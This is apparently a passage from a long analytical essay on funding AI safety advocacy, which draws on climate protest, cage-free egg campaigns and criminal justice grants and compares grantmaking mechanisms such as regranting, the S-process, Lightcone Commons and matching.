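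Experiments have found clearer harm to the activists' own image. Anthropocene Magazine's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025) describes two experiments, in which 178 Australian students and 511 people in Britain read about protests that used either moderate or extreme tactics. The extreme tactics turned people against the activists, but the researchers found no sign that these tactics reduced support for the wider movement. Real protests might do more harm, because sitting in blocked traffic is much more annoying than reading about a protest.

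It remains unclear how much credit Just Stop Oil deserves for Labour's policy. A campaign can influence politicians by forcing them to take a position, even if it doesn't change public opinion. Berglund and colleagues think it is impossible to say whether any party would have acted differently without Just Stop Oil.

### Who paid the price

Police made more than 3,000 arrests during Just Stop Oil's campaign. In July 2024 a court sentenced five of the group's activists to four to five years in prison. The Conservative government cited the group to justify new laws against disruptive protest, and police then used those laws mainly against Just Stop Oil.

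The campaign is not solely to blame for the laws. A bill to criminalise tactics such as blocking roads was already before Parliament when Just Stop Oil appeared, and 63 per cent of the public supported those provisions in February 2022. But the laws also apply to protesters for other causes, so donors to disruptive climate protest may have helped make protest legally riskier for people they never funded, including any British AI campaigners who want to block a road.

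Just Stop Oil's allies also suffered some political damage. A Conservative minister called Labour the "political wing" of Just Stop Oil, and newspapers wrote about the links between the group, Labour and the businessman Dale Vince. Labour won the next election by a landslide, so the damage was evidently limited. Still, AI safety funders fear this kind of guilt by association when they support both protesters and policy institutes.

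Hostility may have affected the fund's donors too. Climate Emergency Fund's *2025 Annual Report* (2026) records a 5,000 per cent rise in the number of anonymous donations in one year, which it attributes to growing political hostility to activists. The report doesn't give the starting number, so the rise could be from two gifts to about a hundred.

Just Stop Oil announced in March 2025 that it would end its disruptive protests, saying it had won its demand. Prison sentences may also have made the protests harder to continue. In Germany, Last Generation has renamed itself New Generation, which the University of Hamburg's *Study of the month* describes as a deliberate change of strategy.

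### The fund in 2026

The fund has outlasted its most famous grantee. In 2025 it made 47 grants to 40 organisations, and it has since appointed a new executive director, Philip Eubanks. But its unaudited accounts show that it spent about $494,000 more than it received in 2025, and its total assets fell from $2.6 million to $1.4 million. It estimates that fully supporting disruptive climate groups would take $12 million a year, nearly three times what it granted in 2025.

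It has also put more effort into building lasting organisations. Its main partner is now the Climate Resistance Incubator, which trains and coaches small teams of organisers to start mass campaigns. By 2026, four of these teams were running campaigns.

One of the fund's two priorities for 2026 is opposing new data centres that run on fossil fuels, a campaign it hopes will "spark the next mass climate movement". Climate donors may therefore find themselves paying for disruptive protests against AI companies. The protesters' aims would only partly overlap with those of AI safety campaigners, since a company could meet the climate demand by switching to clean power and still go on building more powerful AI.

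### What carries over to AI safety

A fund for AI protest could easily copy this legal arrangement and pay organisers' wages under similar agreements. If it supported only lawful marches, it would need much less legal protection than the Climate Emergency Fund does. Its grants could be small, because most protest groups rely mainly on volunteers. A separate fund might suit donors who don't also fund policy institutes that a link to protest could harm. It would help Dustin Moskovitz less, because he came to expect blame even for an independent regrantor's choices.

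The evidence on public opinion is much harder to apply to AI safety. Climate donors entered a large movement with well-known moderate groups. Half the British public already supported Friends of the Earth before the motorway protests, and 82 per cent considered climate change an important issue in a 2023 survey. Someone annoyed by Just Stop Oil had a familiar alternative to support. Probably few people could name a moderate AI safety group, so a radical AI campaign might not lead them to support one. Social Change Lab itself suspects that radical protest helps moderate groups most in large movements where people can easily tell the two apart.

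Low public knowledge could help or hurt AI campaigners. Several readers of the survey warned that radical tactics might backfire on issues that few people support. One of the researchers replied that most people have no view on such issues, so a disruptive protest may lead them to form one for the first time. Some AI proposals poll well, as CeSIA found with red lines in France. But only 7 per cent of people could explain Just Stop Oil's fairly simple demand after fifteen months of publicity, so a campaign for an international treaty on general-purpose AI should expect its message to be distorted.

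Disruption is also most clearly useful for getting attention, which AI now gets without it. A small AI group might still need a stunt to get coverage of its own, since its marches attract hundreds of people rather than a hundred thousand. But PauseAI has ruled out illegal tactics, so the evidence from the M25 is more relevant to StopAI.

Social Change Lab published its findings on the Effective Altruism Forum partly because many effective altruists worried that radical groups would damage a field's reputation. One reader who replied worked mainly on AI safety and had earlier held a climate protest in Singapore, where even a lone demonstrator needs a police permit. The reader had estimated a 1 per cent chance that the protest would affect the national debate, and thought this worth the risk of jail because Singapore had no radical climate groups. The government later strengthened its climate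 targets, but the reader could not show that the protest was the cause. The reader applied ideas about how campaigns work from one catastrophic risk to another, but did not propose a similar protest about AI.

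## One funder's confrontational campaigns on farm animals and criminal justice

While Open Philanthropy avoided stirring up alarm about AI, it funded organisers who wanted to hold prosecutors to account and street protests against restaurant chains. Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna were the main source of money for all of this work, so comparing the programmes helps to separate their general attitude to confrontation from whatever made them cautious about AI.

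### The first grants for cage-free campaigns

Lewis Bollard joined Open Philanthropy in October 2015 to run its farm animal programme. Nearly all American egg farms then kept their hens in battery cages about the size of a microwave oven, with 4 to 11 birds in each. *Initial Grants to Support Corporate Cage-free Reforms* (Bollard, 2016) announced the programme's first three grants, totalling $2.5 million over two years, for campaigns to make food companies stop buying eggs from caged hens. The Humane League and Mercy For Animals got $1 million each, and the Humane Society of the United States got $500,000.

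Bollard argued that the campaigns were cheap and already working. He estimated that companies' pledges would spare 125 million hens a year from cages, and assumed that campaigners had brought the change forward by five years, for a total of 625 million hen-years. Groups had spent roughly $2.5 million on the campaigns, or one dollar for every 250 hen-years. When he included the cost of the first year of his own grants, a 2008 ballot measure in California and every undercover investigation of egg farms, the figure fell to 38 hen-years per dollar.

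Few other donors were interested. Before Open Philanthropy's grants, advocacy groups together spent less than $1 million a year on opposing battery cages and had fewer than seven people working on it full-time. The Humane League said it had run out of donors who wanted to fund its corporate campaigns. Open Philanthropy was therefore as dominant in this field as it was in AI safety, but used its position to expand the campaigns.

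Open Philanthropy knew that the Humane League's tactics were confrontational. Its explanation of its grant to the League listed among the risks that some tactics "seem to have irritated companies and their leaders". The League replied that the tactics brought companies to the negotiating table, and that it singled out no individuals except chief executives. Open Philanthropy funded the larger of the two expansions the League had proposed, which included eight new staff.

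### How a campaign escalates

The campaigns usually began in private. *Why Are US Corporate Cage-Free Campaigns Succeeding?* (Bollard 2017) describes advocates spending years getting to know food companies' buyers and helping them plan the switch to cage-free eggs. If a company refused, the advocates tried to meet its managers again to show them the campaign they were about to launch. Many companies gave in at this stage. The Humane League told the baking company Grupo Bimbo that its campaign would start on 5 December 2015, and on 4 December the company produced a timetable for going cage-free by 2025.

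If the company still held out, supporters signed petitions, complained on its Facebook page and shared videos of hens in its supply chain. Activists protested outside its shops and restaurants. Against the most stubborn companies, the groups bought advertisements near the head office, asked celebrities such as Brad Pitt to write letters, and bought shares so they could propose shareholder resolutions.

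Much of the pressure came from making a small group look large. Humane League staff told Animal Charity Evaluators, which recommends animal charities to donors, that they had organised protests across the country to make the Cheesecake Factory think they had "an army on the ground". At the start of a later campaign against the caterer Aramark, 35 people filled the whole block in front of its headquarters.

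Open Philanthropy's money moved at least one group towards direct pressure on a company. Mercy For Animals had worked on cages almost entirely through undercover investigations until it began talking to the funder about support. In January 2016 it launched a major campaign against the grocer Safeway, which gave in by early March. The Humane League had already chosen its tactics and used its grant to do more of the same.

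Bollard was unsure how much the grants had achieved. In 2016 he worried that they had been unnecessary, and a year later he wrote that much or all of the success might have been inevitable after the early pledges, which companies made before the funding began. He was more confident that the companies would not have made their pledges without campaigners. In April 2012 Burger King promised to go cage-free, but advocates then turned to the crates that confine pregnant pigs, and for two years no other major food company followed. The big pledges began only after advocates returned to eggs in late 2014.

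That is fairly good evidence, but Faunalytics' *Tactics In Practice* notes that ten American states have banned battery cages or restricted the sale of eggs from caged hens, so some companies may have been preparing for rules they expected anyway.

### Promises kept and broken

By April 2017 more than 200 American companies had made pledges, including the 25 largest grocers. Bollard and Buckland (2025) put the worldwide total in the summer of 2025 at over 2,700 companies, while Open Philanthropy's *A Case Study on Corporate Campaigns for Farm Animal Welfare* (2025) put it at over 3,400.

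*Global Cage-Free Egg Fulfillment Rate Jumps to 92%* (Sarfas, 2025) reports that companies had fulfilled 92 per cent of the pledges due by the end of 2024. But the figure counts a single hotel's pledge the same as a supermarket chain's, and it excludes pledges due in 2025, the deadline most companies had set.

The results look weaker when measured by the number of hens. In the United States, 46 per cent of hens were cage-free by mid-2025, up from about 6 per cent at the start of 2016. Meeting every American pledge would have required 62 to 80 per cent, according to Rethink Priorities' *Corporate campaigns affect 9 to 120 years of chicken life per dollar spent*. Even if every cage-free hen had laid for companies that made pledges, those companies would have delivered only 58 to 74 per cent of what they promised.

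Several large companies have since retreated. Kroger, one of the biggest wins of 2016, missed its 2025 deadline, according to Humane World for Animals' *Kroger breaks its promise on animal welfare*. LiveNews.co.nz's *Asia Left Behind* (2026) lists ten international companies that had not confirmed meeting their pledges in Asia. Unilever plans to drop its worldwide goal, Kraft Heinz now limits its commitment to North America and Europe, and Sodexo has set deadlines as late as 2035 in some countries. Grupo Bimbo, which had produced its timetable a day before the threatened campaign, says it faces obstacles to completing the change on time.

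Campaigners have gone back to shaming companies. The Humane League's *As Cage-Free Egg Supply Peaks, New Report Highlights Manufacturers Risking Brand Trust* (2026) announces a "Hall of Shame" of food manufacturers, including Land O'Lakes and Flowers Foods, which removed their cage-free policies and missed their deadlines.

### Chicken-years per dollar

The 2019 estimate by Rethink Priorities, a research group, covers every charity's campaigns worldwide between 2005 and 2018 for laying hens and chickens raised for meat. The author estimated how many birds the pledges covered and subtracted the hens that would have been cage-free anyway. He then multiplied by the share of pledges he expected companies to keep and by the number of years the change would last, and divided by what the campaigns had cost. He was 90 per cent confident that the campaigns affected between 9 and 120 years of chicken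 life per dollar.

Much of the estimate's width comes from the number of years, which he put at anywhere from 4 to 36. He expected companies to keep 48 to 84 per cent of their cage-free promises, and on the calculation above, the American companies are probably within or below that range. The costs exclude volunteers' time, campaigns for laws and any later spending to enforce the pledges. The last omission matters more now that campaigners are spending money on enforcement.

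Many of the bird numbers came from Bollard's unpublished estimates, so the result is not fully independent of the funder. The US Department of Agriculture did reach a similar total for American hens, however. The result is also an average for past campaigns, so it doesn't show what an extra dollar would achieve. Still, no campaign for a pause in AI development has a comparable estimate.

### The criminal justice grants

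Open Philanthropy's *Criminal Justice Reform* describes a programme that ran from 2015 to 2021 and aimed to substantially reduce the number of people in American prisons and jails. According to Fox News, the largest recipient was the Alliance for Safety and Justice, which wants to replace imprisonment with community safety work and received $11.75 million in three grants between 2016 and 2018. Fox also reported that JustLeadershipUSA, which compares the prison system to slavery, received $4.44 million. Together, these sums make up about an eighth of the more than $130 million that the programme gave. Fox was attacking the funder, but the spokesperson's reply, as Fox quoted it, did not dispute either sum.

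Some grants paid for organisers directly. Longterm Wiki's *Forward Justice* describes a $75,000 grant to hire two people in North Carolina, who would expand a local grassroots group and teach the public about holding prosecutors to account. PauseAI US could have benefited from a grant of this size and kind.

In November 2021 Open Philanthropy moved its criminal justice work to a new organisation, Just Impact, run by the same staff. Robinson and Berger (2021), in *Our Criminal Justice Reform Program Is Now an Independent Organization*, explained that global health charities could do more good per dollar than programmes for people in rich countries. They thought the team had done well, so they preferred to make the programme independent rather than close it. They hoped an independent organisation would attract other donors and find it easier to pursue its own strategy, and they wanted to learn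 whether to spin out other mature programmes.

They gave Just Impact about $50 million over three and a half years, or about $14 million a year, down from an average of nearly $22 million a year before. Five other donors promised $39 million at the start, according to Inside Philanthropy's *With More Donors on Board* (2021).

None of the published reasons for the separation concerned controversy. It may still have played a part, since Moskovitz later described being blamed over Chesa Boudin, but a donor trying to escape controversy would be unlikely to provide more than half of the new body's initial money. The separation did not protect the funder. In 2026, Fox used grants made before 2021 against it and quoted a statement on immigration enforcement that one former grantee had made that January.

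### What could explain the caution on AI

A general dislike of confrontation cannot explain why Open Philanthropy funded no AI protest groups. Karnofsky published his warning about publicity in 2016, the same year that Bollard announced grants for campaigns that shamed companies. Open Philanthropy continued to support such campaigns. It later gave The Humane League $10 million, according to Longterm Wiki, and in August 2025, a few months after rejecting the Center for AI Policy, it called corporate campaigns one of the most promising ways to reduce animal suffering.

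The funder may object to breaking the law. In its 2025 summary, it approvingly quotes a Humane League leader's conclusion that "smashing a window was not going to stop factory farming". But PauseAI also forbids illegal tactics, so this objection would only justify refusing to fund groups like StopAI.

Four differences between the causes are better candidates.

| Possible reason | Farm animals | Criminal justice | AI | Has the funder cited it? |
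|---|---|---|---|---|
| A clear demand with a measurable result | Yes | Less so | Not for a worldwide pause, but possible for a single company | Yes, for farm animals; Karnofsky favoured measurable AI work in 2025 |
| A movement with a record of success | Small, but winning | Established groups | Very little before 2023 | Yes, for farm animals |
| Targets that were not also partners | Mostly | Mostly | No | In part, when Karnofsky feared losing AI researchers' help |
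| Less fear of a harmful law | Yes | Yes | No | Yes, as a reason for caution on AI |

Bollard cited measurable results more than anything else. He preferred campaigns to leaflets about veganism partly because campaigns produced a series of visible wins. Measurable results still attract donors to this work. Bollard told Forbes Croatia's *AI boom je stvorio novu generaciju mladih filantropa* that he had raised $40 million in 2026 for work against factory farming, and most of the donors to an earlier podcast appeal worked for AI companies. But measurability is a weak explanation for the AI programme's choices, because Open Philanthropy's criminal justice programme paid for two organisers in North Carolina even though it is hard to tell how many people their work kept out of prison.

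The Humane League's record was clearly stronger than anything AI campaigners could show. Before its grant, it had helped win at least 67 pledges. It had 27 staff and an annual budget of at least $1.3 million by then, though it had spent less than $250,000 in total on corporate campaigns. A lack of past success is a good reason to make a campaign group's first grant small, but not to refuse one, because a group without money has little chance to build a record.

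Open Philanthropy's partnership with potential targets probably mattered more. A protest at OpenAI, which it had funded, could have strained relationships that the rest of its AI programme needed, while a protest at Safeway put none of its AI or global health work at risk. The funder has never publicly compared its causes in this way. But the egg campaigners advised companies while also threatening them, so pressure does not always create hostility.

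The reason the funder stated most often for AI was the fear of a harmful law. That reason fits well with its support for the egg campaigns, because a company can reverse a pledge that proves mistaken. Unilever is now reversing its pledge, although most advocates think it was right. Uncertainty alone did not stop the funder, which in 2017 was still investigating how much better cage-free systems were for hens after spending $6.8 million on campaigns for them. The criminal justice grants aimed to change laws and official policy, but there the funder was confident that governments could lock up fewer people and make communities safer.

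The people in charge also differed. Bollard prioritised cage-free campaigns soon after he arrived, while Karnofsky, who was wary of publicity, built the AI programme himself. With different staff, the same donors might have funded AI campaigns earlier. The comparison can't separate this explanation from the others, because the programmes differed in both leader and subject.

A campaign against a single AI company would come close to distinguishing these two explanations. PauseAI UK's letter about Google DeepMind's broken safety promises resembles the campaigns against companies that abandoned their egg pledges. It concerned specific promises that outsiders could check, and it needed no new law. If Coefficient Giving refused to fund a well-run campaign of this kind, fear of bad legislation could not be the reason, and its ties to the AI companies would become a much more likely reason.

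## Whether a dominant funder should support several tactics

Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna's money has paid for both negotiation and street protest on behalf of hens, so the organization that distributes it has experience supporting several tactics in one cause. Whether it should do the same in AI safety depends on how quickly the returns on each tactic diminish, how the tactics affect one another and who else would pay for them.

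### Reasons to spread the money

The best opportunities for any tactic run out. A funder's first million dollars for policy research goes to the most promising institute, and its hundredth million goes to one that barely met the funder's standards. By then, the next million may be better spent on a tactic that the funder likes less but nobody has funded.

Coefficient Giving accepts this reasoning in general. In his annual letter for 2025, its chief executive, Alexander Berger, describes trying to equalise marginal returns, which means moving money until the last dollar does about as much good in one place as in another. He likes this approach partly because it is "relatively strategy-agnostic", so anything good enough gets funded, whatever the theory behind it. The "especially high bar" for lobbying groups, which the Center for AI Policy failed to meet, is consistent with this approach only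 if lobbying has drawbacks that research doesn't.

Berger also writes that Coefficient Giving has no single theory of how to make AI go well and is spreading its bets. This works as insurance if the bets can fail separately. Suppose inside work has a 30 per cent chance of preventing a catastrophe and outside work has a 10 per cent chance. If the two are independent, pursuing both gives a 37 per cent chance (1 − 0.7 × 0.9). If both would fail for the same reason, such as a government refusing to regulate AI at all, adding outside work helps much less. Public campaigns are fairly likely to fail separately from inside work, because they might move a politician who doesn't want advice and would ignore a policy memo.

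Small grants can also show a funder what works. Berger made some of the first grants to the YIMBY ("yes in my back yard") movement, which campaigns for more housing. The grants were small but made his employer the movement's biggest funder, and he credits its grantees with leading the way to major reforms in New York and California. MATS, now a major grantee, got its first $250,000 when it was a student side project. Berger chose these examples because they succeeded, so they don't show how often small grants succeed, but the YIMBY grants show that the funder has been willing to try out advocacy on a small budget when the subject was housing.

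A funder would learn less from AI campaigns. Campos and Schiff point out that some of the dangers the field worries about may appear only in the future, which limits feedback on its strategies. A trial could still show whether a group can keep its volunteers or get a company to answer a specific demand.

Open Philanthropy also had a doctrine of worldview diversification, which meant dividing its money among several worldviews it found plausible instead of giving it all to the one it found most convincing. A worldview here is a set of debatable beliefs and values that favours a certain kind of giving, such as the view that animal suffering matters nearly as much as human suffering. Berger's letter still mentions budget decisions "across worldviews".

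The doctrine doesn't automatically extend to tactics, because evidence could in principle settle whether protests work, whereas no experiment will settle how much a hen's suffering matters. But there is still so little evidence on AI campaigns that disagreements among funders and campaigners mostly come from how far they trust AI companies, what they think moves politicians and how much time they think is left. A funder that reserves money for moral views it only partly shares could reasonably do the same for political views.

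### Reasons to specialise

Some tactics may damage others. The climate studies found small effects on public opinion in both directions, and there seems to be no comparable study of AI campaigns. This risk is greatest when a protest group and a policy institute share a funder.

A funder that judges research well may still choose campaigns badly. A bad choice could do more than waste the grant, since a large gift to a poorly run group might make it the public face of the field. But inexperience is a better argument for delegating than for giving nothing, because a funder can hire people who know politics, as Open Philanthropy did in 2025, or let someone else choose.

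Money from a billionaire can also weaken a protest. A march impresses politicians partly because people gave up their free time for it, and if a rich donor funded it, opponents will say the donor bought the crowd. David Sacks made a similar accusation against donors who had avoided protest, but it would be more accurate against a donor who paid for most of a march. The damage probably depends more on the donor's share of a group's income than on the size of the grant.

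A dominant funder could reasonably specialise if other donors covered the rest, and to some extent they do. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* lists recommendations of $777,000 for the Foundation for American Innovation, which Open Philanthropy had stopped supporting, and $1.3 million for Lightcone Infrastructure, which Good Ventures had dropped. An evaluator in the fund's next round writes in *SFF is very suboptimal* (2026) that Good Ventures is often happy for other donors to skip the groups it fully funds and support good projects that it won't fund.

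But the same evaluator reports that the Survival and Flourishing Fund had recently introduced confusing eligibility rules, some meant to keep it from funding a large share of advocacy projects. A funder that leaves campaigning to other funders should check that they still want to pay for it.

### An illustrative allocation

An example with invented numbers shows how these considerations trade off. A funder has 100 units to spend, x on inside work and y on outside work, and the value of the result is 4 ln(x) + ln(y). The natural logarithm, ln, gives diminishing returns because each doubling of a budget adds the same value, however large the budget already is. The 4 makes doubling the inside budget worth four times as much as doubling the outside budget.

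The next unit of inside work is worth 4/x and the next unit of outside work is worth 1/y. If one is worth more than the other, the funder gains by moving money towards it, so the best split makes the two values equal. That happens when x = 4y, which gives 80 units to inside work and 20 to outside work.

If other donors already give 5 units to outside work, the next outside unit is worth only 1/(y + 5). The best split is then x = 4(y + 5), so the funder should give 16 units to outside work and 84 to inside work.

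Suppose instead that nobody else gives, but each outside unit does 0.05 of damage through the funder's reputation. The funder should stop where 1/y − 0.05 = 4/(100 − y), at about 10.6 units. The damage is large enough to cancel the entire value of the 20th outside unit, yet it cuts the outside budget by only about half.

| Situation | Best inside spending | Best outside spending |
|---|---|---|
| No other donors and no reputational cost | 80 | 20 |
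| Other donors give 5 to outside work | 84 | 16 |
| Reputational cost of 0.05 per outside unit | 89.4 | 10.6 |
| Both | 94.2 | 5.8 |

Berger also seems to treat reputation as something to weigh against benefits rather than as a veto. When Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, asked him about causes that other philanthropists find strange, such as shrimp welfare, he answered that "being weird is a cost" but that supporting such causes is a healthy role for philanthropy.

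The result depends heavily on the logarithm, which makes the first units of outside work extremely valuable. With no other donors, the best outside budget is therefore always above zero, whatever the cost per unit. The curve would not fit a campaign that achieves nothing below some minimum size, or one that soon runs out of useful ways to spend money. AI protest could plausibly run out in this way. A fifth of Coefficient Giving's billion-dollar budget for 2026 would be $200 million, while PauseAI's most ambitious request was for $3.5 million. The example gives a reason to doubt that the right share is zero, but doesn't show that it is a fifth.

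Giving nothing to outside work can be right under other assumptions. If other donors gave it 25 units, the next unit would be worth 1/25, or 0.04. The funder's 100th unit of inside work is worth the same, so the funder should leave outside work to the other donors. If they gave only 5 units, the next would be worth 0.2, but reputational harm of 0.16 per unit would reduce that to 0.04 and lead to the same answer.

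The damage might also come all at once, if officials trusted the funder's policy institutes less as soon as it paid for any protest, however small. If other donors gave 5 units, the funder's grant of 16 would still be worth making as long as the damage cut the effectiveness of its inside work by less than 17 per cent. A trial grant of 1 unit would be worth making only if the loss was below 3.5 per cent. A funder with this worry should either commit seriously to outside work or stay out of it, because a token grant would bring most of the harm and little of the benefit.

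Doubt about whether campaigns help at all matters even more. Suppose the funder shares the uncertainty Luke Muehlhauser described about whether outside work does good or harm, and gives it a 60 per cent chance of doing good and a 40 per cent chance of doing equal harm. The expected value of outside work falls to a fifth of what it would be if the funder were sure it did good, and the best outside budget falls from 20 units to just under 5. If other donors already give 5 units, the funder's best outside budget is zero. A funder that only thinks inside work is several times better should still fund some campaigning, but one that sees a large chance of campaigns backfiring has a coherent reason to refuse.

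### Regranting and the S-process

A funder that wants variety but distrusts its own judgement of campaigns can let other people choose, most simply through regranting, as the FTX Future Fund did. Regranting adds variety only if the regrantors disagree with the funder and with one another. Regrantors who know the same people and share a distaste for protest will all refuse to fund a march. In *Introducing Lightcone Commons*, Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi, 2026) warns that regranting organisations tend to be bureaucratic and conservative and to make correlated mistakes.

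Regranting gives a donor little protection from blame, as Moskovitz's advisers warned him.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund uses a more elaborate method, the S-process (short for "simulation process"). Each evaluator draws a curve for each applicant they assess, showing how much good the next dollar would do at every level of funding. The funder draws similar curves for the evaluators, showing how much money he wants each of them to direct. An algorithm then cycles through the evaluators, distributing money on each one's behalf according to their curves, as the Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023) explained after an earlier round.

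The S-process protects minority opinions. Suppose one evaluator rates a protest group 9 out of 10 and another rates it 1, while both give a research institute 6. A committee that averages the scores will prefer the institute, by 6 to 5. In the S-process, the first evaluator can send money to the protest group and the second can't stop it.

The 2025 round had twelve evaluators, six on a main track and three each on tracks for freedom and fairness. Encode, which campaigns for AI legislation, got $504,000 from the freedom evaluators and $12,000 from the main ones. The fund also ran a simulated evaluator that averaged everyone's curves. It recommended nothing for Encode, but $431,000 for GovAI and $676,000 for FAR AI, a technical research group. This is consistent with averaging favouring groups that few people object to, though Encode may also have needed less by then because of the freedom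 evaluators' money.

The freedom evaluators also directed $14 million, although the fund had estimated only $2–4 million. Jaan Tallinn, the funder, decides how much to defer to each evaluator, so he evidently found their choices convincing. The S-process can therefore show a donor good options he might not have looked for himself.

Four groups that press for AI laws (Encode, the AI Policy Institute, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund and the Secure AI Project) were to receive a total of $3.3 million, about a tenth of the round's $34.3 million. That is well above the 2.5 per cent suggested for direct advocacy across the field, though the two figures use different definitions. No PauseAI organisation appears on the published list. Perhaps none applied, but separate evaluators from one community can also overlook the same things.

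In the S-process, the fund names Tallinn as the source of every grant on its list, and he can adjust the final amounts. *SFF is very suboptimal* describes the system as designed to avoid giving the funder's power to the evaluators. Tallinn gets a wider range of advice but remains responsible for the grants.

The method is also slow and takes a lot of work. The 2026 evaluator complained that decisions came five months after the application deadline and that the job took far more than the promised 30 hours. Another evaluator's curves at first implied that no applicant could make good use of more than $1.7 million, which would have penalised any group planning a large campaign. The fund's organiser replied that preliminary "speculation grants" are meant to get money out faster, and that the people who award them had approved more than $8 million in April and May 2026. Mowshowitz, who has been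 an evaluator four times, thought the criticisms were valid and the process was under strain, but still viewed it positively.

### Lightcone Commons

Oliver Habryka designed Lightcone Commons to open the S-process to many donors at once. *Lightcone Commons* (Habryka, 2026) explains that funders and evaluators each list the order in which they would spend their money. When two funders want to support the same group, they split the cost in proportion to their total budgets. If a funder with $10 million and another with $5 million both wanted to give a group $90,000, they would pay $60,000 and $30,000. If the larger funder wanted the group to have $150,000, it would pay the remaining $60,000 alone.

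501(c)(4) groups may apply, and no funder or evaluator can block a grant that someone else wants to make. A donor who dislikes protest can leave a protest group off their own list but can't keep it out of the round. This addresses the main problem with a dominant funder, which is that its refusal may be final elsewhere.

Habryka expected the first round to distribute about $20 million and planned to announce recommendations by 23 October 2026. Moskovitz tentatively offered about $5 million, with $10 million over the first year if the round went well. Tallinn offered $10 million if other donors matched it. Moskovitz's $10 million would be only 1 per cent of Coefficient Giving's planned budget for 2026, but it would let people outside his usual staff recommend how to spend it.

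The evaluators Habryka had confirmed included Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who want an international halt to superintelligence development and might well support campaigns for a pause. But Habryka introduced the group as researchers, writers and grantmakers, and named nobody whose main experience was in organising or lobbying. The platform lets funders bring their own evaluators, so a donor who wanted better judgement of campaigns could hire an experienced organiser.

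Lightcone Commons shields its donors even less than ordinary regranting does. Each funder sees the final list of grants and must approve their own allocation before the round closes, so none can claim they didn't know about a grant. Two donors, who together offered at least $5 million, chose to stay anonymous. Anonymity protects a donor better than any allocation method, but it exposes the campaign to the suspicions that PauseAI UK tried to address with its rules on secret gifts.

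The platform also has a faster form of regranting, in which a funder gives a trusted person a budget to spend immediately. If that person gives a project $10,000, the first $10,000 awarded to the project in the next round refills the budget. Regrantors can keep making grants if later evaluators like the projects they back. Otherwise, they will run out of money unless a funder tops them up. This would suit a protest organiser who has to act within days, but it penalises regrantors who favour campaigns that later evaluators don't like.

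### Matching small gifts

Matching is a stronger answer to the charge that a billionaire has bought a movement. The donor pledges to add a fixed amount for every dollar others give, up to a limit. The Survival and Flourishing Fund introduced such pledges in 2025, with example rates of 0.5, 1 and 3 dollars for each outside dollar. It recommended $9.7 million in matching pledges, 28 per cent of the round, and its algorithm favoured applicants who accepted matching.

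The matching rate determines how much a group depends on the matching donor. If the group's only income is the match and the donations being matched, the donor supplies a third of its money at a rate of 0.5, half at a rate of 1 and three-quarters at a rate of 3. A donor who wants a campaign to answer to its supporters should choose a low rate.

The fund's announcement describes matching outside donations in general, so a single gift from another rich person might use up a whole pledge. For a protest group, it would be better to match only the first £100 or so from each supporter. The match would then depend on how many people cared enough to donate, which is fairly good evidence of public support and doesn't require experts to judge the group's tactics.

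Matching has its own problems. Supporters may have given anyway, and if the donor would have given the full amount without a match, the offer misleads people about what their gift achieves. New groups with few supporters would get little, so they would still need an ordinary grant to start. Habryka dropped Lightcone Commons' special treatment of matching pledges and asked evaluators to treat them as ordinary evidence of cost-effectiveness.

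Matching grants can't hide the donor either, but they let the donor answer critics better. A donor who paid half of a campaign's costs by matching contributions from thousands of people can show that the campaign had support of its own.

### Separate legal bodies

Donors often divide their giving among several organisations, sometimes for legal reasons. One use of the Open Philanthropy Action Fund, for example, is to keep lobbying grants out of a private foundation. Lightcone Commons has a non-profit for charitable gifts and a company for grants to other recipients. These arrangements serve their legal purpose well.

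They protect a donor's reputation much less well. Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point* notes that Good Ventures has no staff of its own and that Tuna and Moskovitz work closely with Coefficient Giving, which they co-founded. Journalists have readily linked the two donors to both organisations, and making the criminal justice programme independent didn't protect its original funder either.

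A separate fund for campaigns would be more convincingly independent if it had an endowment the donor couldn't take back, a board the donor didn't appoint and money from other people. Each of these would also reduce the donor's control. The donor would probably still take some blame for a protest, but the policy institutes the donor funds could truthfully say that the people who chose their grants had nothing to do with it. Since the strongest argument against mixing tactics is the possible harm to insiders, protecting the institutes may be more useful than protecting the donor.

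### Coefficient Giving's call for more funders

Coefficient Giving wants other donors to join it. When it changed its name, it offered free advice to anyone who wanted to give away a large amount, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy. Over the previous two years, outside donors had given more than $300 million on its recommendation, mostly for global health. According to Berger's letter, the team working with other donors had grown from two to ten people.

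More donors would make Coefficient Giving's grantees less dependent on one couple's fortune and on what that couple is comfortable funding. Staff have already sent other donors projects that Good Ventures didn't want to fund, and they could do the same with campaigns. But a donor who follows Coefficient Giving's advice adds money, not a second opinion. If the staff doubt that protest works, ten new donors who rely on them will turn down the same groups as Good Ventures.

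This could matter a great deal as people who made money from AI start giving. Smith reports that Coefficient Giving is a favourite of Anthropic's executives and is expected to become one of the two main channels for the new philanthropy, along with the OpenAI Foundation. Berger told him that it is "definitely not the Anthropic Foundation". Even if he is right that it is independent, the field could gain many donors while about as few people as now decide which tactics deserve money. Coefficient Giving could reduce that risk by encouraging some new donors to use evaluators it didn't train or choose, including people who have run campaigns.
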